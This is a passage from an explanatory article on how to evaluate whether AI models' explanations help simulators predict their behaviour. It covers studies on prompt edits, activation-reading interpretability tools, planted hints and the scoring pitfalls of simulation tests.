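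Two other experiments found no advantage for step-by-step reasoning. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), short justifications did slightly better than step-by-step reasoning on yes-or-no questions from a general-knowledge test. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' final explanations helped more than their private reasoning, which was about five times as long. There is therefore no general ranking of explanation types, and the SQuAD result may not extend to pairs of questions that don't share a passage.

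The way that researchers generate the second question matters too. In the general-knowledge experiment, Hong and Roth compared questions that language models had written freely with four kinds of controlled edit:

- replacing a key term with a related one
- changing a quantifier, such as "all" to "some"
- contradicting something that the original question assumes
- adding one or two relevant facts

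With a weaker simulator, replacing a term produced the largest gain in four of six settings. With a stronger one, changing a quantifier was among the best and most stable methods. Adding facts was much less useful with the stronger simulator, which already predicted 62.7% of those answers without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one. The controlled edits generally gave more stable results than freely written questions, but no method was always best. An evaluator who used only one method could attribute a result to the explanations when it came from the choice of questions.

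A score of 40.5% on yes-or-no questions is worse than random guessing. The simulators first had to decide whether they could infer the answer, so the weaker one may often have given no answer, and part of its gain could come from answering more often. Requiring a guess or a probability for every question would remove this ambiguity.

Explanations helped weak simulators more than strong ones. In the general-knowledge experiment, the average gain was about 31 points for the weaker simulator and 15 for the stronger. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 32B from 65.0% to 76.9%, and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. A strong simulator has less room to improve, but the skill score, which accounts for this, was also lower for Gemini 3 Flash (0.23) than for Qwen 3 32B (0.34). The comparison is imperfect because Gemini 3 Flash made predictions for fewer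 pairs.

Hong and Roth also asked human participants to predict the answers of a "robot" and told them not to give their own opinion. The participants' predictions improved when they saw explanations.

### Predicting the effects of edits to a prompt

Questions about patients or general knowledge may not show whether explanations help with the strange mistakes that users want explained. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for such mistakes in models' responses to real user prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. A second language model then investigated the cause by editing the prompt and counting how many of 30 new responses to each edited version contained the mistake.

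The researchers turned the results into claims that an edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by 15 or less, and they left claims between these limits out of the test. These thresholds give the following labels for the randomNum mistake.

| Edit | Responses with the mistake | Change in points | Label |
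|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 | | |
| Rename the parameters a and b | 1 of 30 | −83 | True |
| Rename them range and offset | 6 of 30 | −67 | True |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 13 of 30 | −43 | Left out |
| Rename them upper and lower | 17 of 30 | −30 | Left out |
| Add a comment on what the parameters do | 22 of 30 | −13 | False |
| Show the function without the other code | 28 of 30 | +7 | False |

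The wide gap between the limits protects the labels from sampling noise, which can easily shift a difference between two such rates by 13 points. But the labels discard much of what the experiments measured. They treat a fall of 67 points the same as one of 83, and they leave out medium-sized effects. They also ignore the direction of a change, so if a behaviour occurs in half of the responses, a simulator that predicts an edit will make it universal is marked right even if the edit eliminates it. And if a behaviour occurs in only 30% of responses, removing it entirely is too small a change to be labelled true.

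Suppose someone explains the randomNum mistake by saying that it vanishes whenever the parameters are renamed. This explanation gets both of the true renaming claims right, and the test never penalises it for upper and lower, where the mistake remained in 17 of 30 responses. Squared error would reveal the problem, because for upper and lower alone, predicting a rate of zero gives more than three times the squared error of the no-change baseline. Over all three renamings, the same prediction has a skill score of 0.71 against that baseline.

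An evaluator can keep this information by asking the simulator for the new rate and scoring the predicted change with squared error. Thirty responses give a noisy estimate for a single edit, but the evaluator can subtract the noise floor from the average loss. Yes-or-no labels still provide a useful second score for readers who only want to know which edits have a large effect.

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools for interpreting a model's activations. Activation oracles answer questions about the activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders break them into labelled features. The simulator read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with or without one of the tools. The score in the next table is the chance that the simulator gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random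 false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Simulator | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any simulator's predictions about Gemma 3 27B. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second explained model, Qwen 3 8B, and with different numbers of tool calls. They had kept only claims with a concrete cause and a single, repeatable edit, but removing these filters didn't change the result either.

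One likely reason is that these tools describe a model's internal state at one input, while the claims concern a difference between two. Of 479 true claims the researchers checked, the natural-language autoencoder had stated the causal relationship for only three. In one conversation, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the simulator wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

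The natural-language autoencoder made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to predict no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The score in the table barely changed because it depends only on the order of the probabilities, and lowering them all equally preserves that order. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false claims makes such a shift visible.

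These results cover only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that intervene in the model, because changing the prompt or the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the simulator has to predict.

The models' own explanations did no better in this setting. When two Qwen models explained their unexpected behaviours, the explanations did not help any of five simulators. After the researchers trained the models on explanations from earlier investigations, the new explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones with confident claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Mayne and colleagues reached a more positive result because they studied classifications of structured records rather than odd behaviour on open-ended prompts.

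### Planted hints and balanced tests

Many researchers avoid having to search for the cause of an answer by adding a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and checking whether the answer changes when they remove it. This gives them a known cause, but a model could learn to mention hints without learning to explain anything else. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence of this from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), in which models were trained to give more faithful reasoning. The training led to an improvement of 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions.

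Karvonen and colleagues did the reverse, training models to predict the effects of many different edits and then testing them on hints. In one test, a user described a personal conflict, gave an opinion on who was to blame and asked the model to judge. The model then had to predict whether its verdict would change without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen 3 8B answered yes every time, and a much larger Qwen model answered no every time. The verdict changed in 150 cases and stayed the same in 150, so both models were 50% accurate. In an unbalanced test, one of them would have scored above 50% without distinguishing between the cases.

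After training, Qwen 3 8B answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of the others, for an accuracy of about 87%. The larger model still answered yes in only 11% of the cases where yes was the correct answer.

The training gave no sign of special self-knowledge. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen 3 8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same held with the roles reversed. This does not directly contradict the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, because their models wrote explanations without special training. Karvonen and colleagues mention that other researchers have used hints to find self-knowledge in this pair of models, and suggest that a more varied task may require more training data before self-knowledge appears.

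### Simulators that solve the task themselves

In forward simulation, a simulator can often do well by ignoring the explained model and answering the question itself. Poché and colleagues investigated this with text classifiers. They gave simulators three kinds of explanation: concepts that the classifier uses, words that influenced it, and written justifications. For three of the four simulators, explanations improved predictions only slightly. On film reviews, the simulators' predictions matched the true labels almost perfectly, whatever information they received.

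The content of an explanation sometimes seemed not to matter. In a task with the classes "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon", one method described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against that class. Another method used words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted in its favour. The simulators averaged 71.2% accuracy with either method. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

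Poché and colleagues say that these results do not prove that the simulators did not use the explanations. The explanations may have added little to the information the simulators already had. An evaluator could tell these possibilities apart by including a model whose exact rule is known, such as the loan formula. If a simulator predicts poorly even when given the correct formula, the problem is in the simulator rather than the explanation.

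Oversampling the explained model's errors makes the task-solving shortcut less effective. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time, and a simulator predicts all of its correct answers but only 40% of its errors. An explanation then helps the simulator predict 60% of the errors. On ordinary inputs, the simulator's accuracy rises from 97% to 98%, which is easy to miss. If half of the test inputs are errors, it rises from 70% to 80%. The test still needs inputs that the classifier gets right, because in a two-class task a simulator could predict every error by always choosing the false label. Since oversampling changes the mix of inputs, the evaluator has to reweight the results to estimate the simulator's accuracy in ordinary use.

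In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the explained models answered correctly only about 58% of the time, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would have predicted their answers poorly. But language models can make the same mistakes, so a simulator may predict another model's error by making it too. Comparing the simulator's accuracy with and without the explanation accounts for this, unlike comparing its predictions with the true labels.

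Another way to block the shortcut is to hide the class names. The simulator gets labels such as "Class 0" instead of "surgeon" and has to infer what they mean from examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different problem. They tested an explanation that only links "Class 0" to the concept "surgeon", without describing how the classifier decides. It beat every real method that produces concepts, because it revealed the hidden class names and the simulator could then solve the task itself.

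Removing the class names from explanations would not fully prevent this leak, since words like "scalpel" and "operation" also reveal the class. Poché and colleagues recommend including the explanation that only names the class as a baseline, to show how much of a score leakage alone could produce. An evaluator could also give the class names to every simulator, with or without an explanation, so that leaking them gives no advantage. But the simulators could then solve the task directly again, so the test would need a large share of the classifier's errors to show whether an explanation adds anything.
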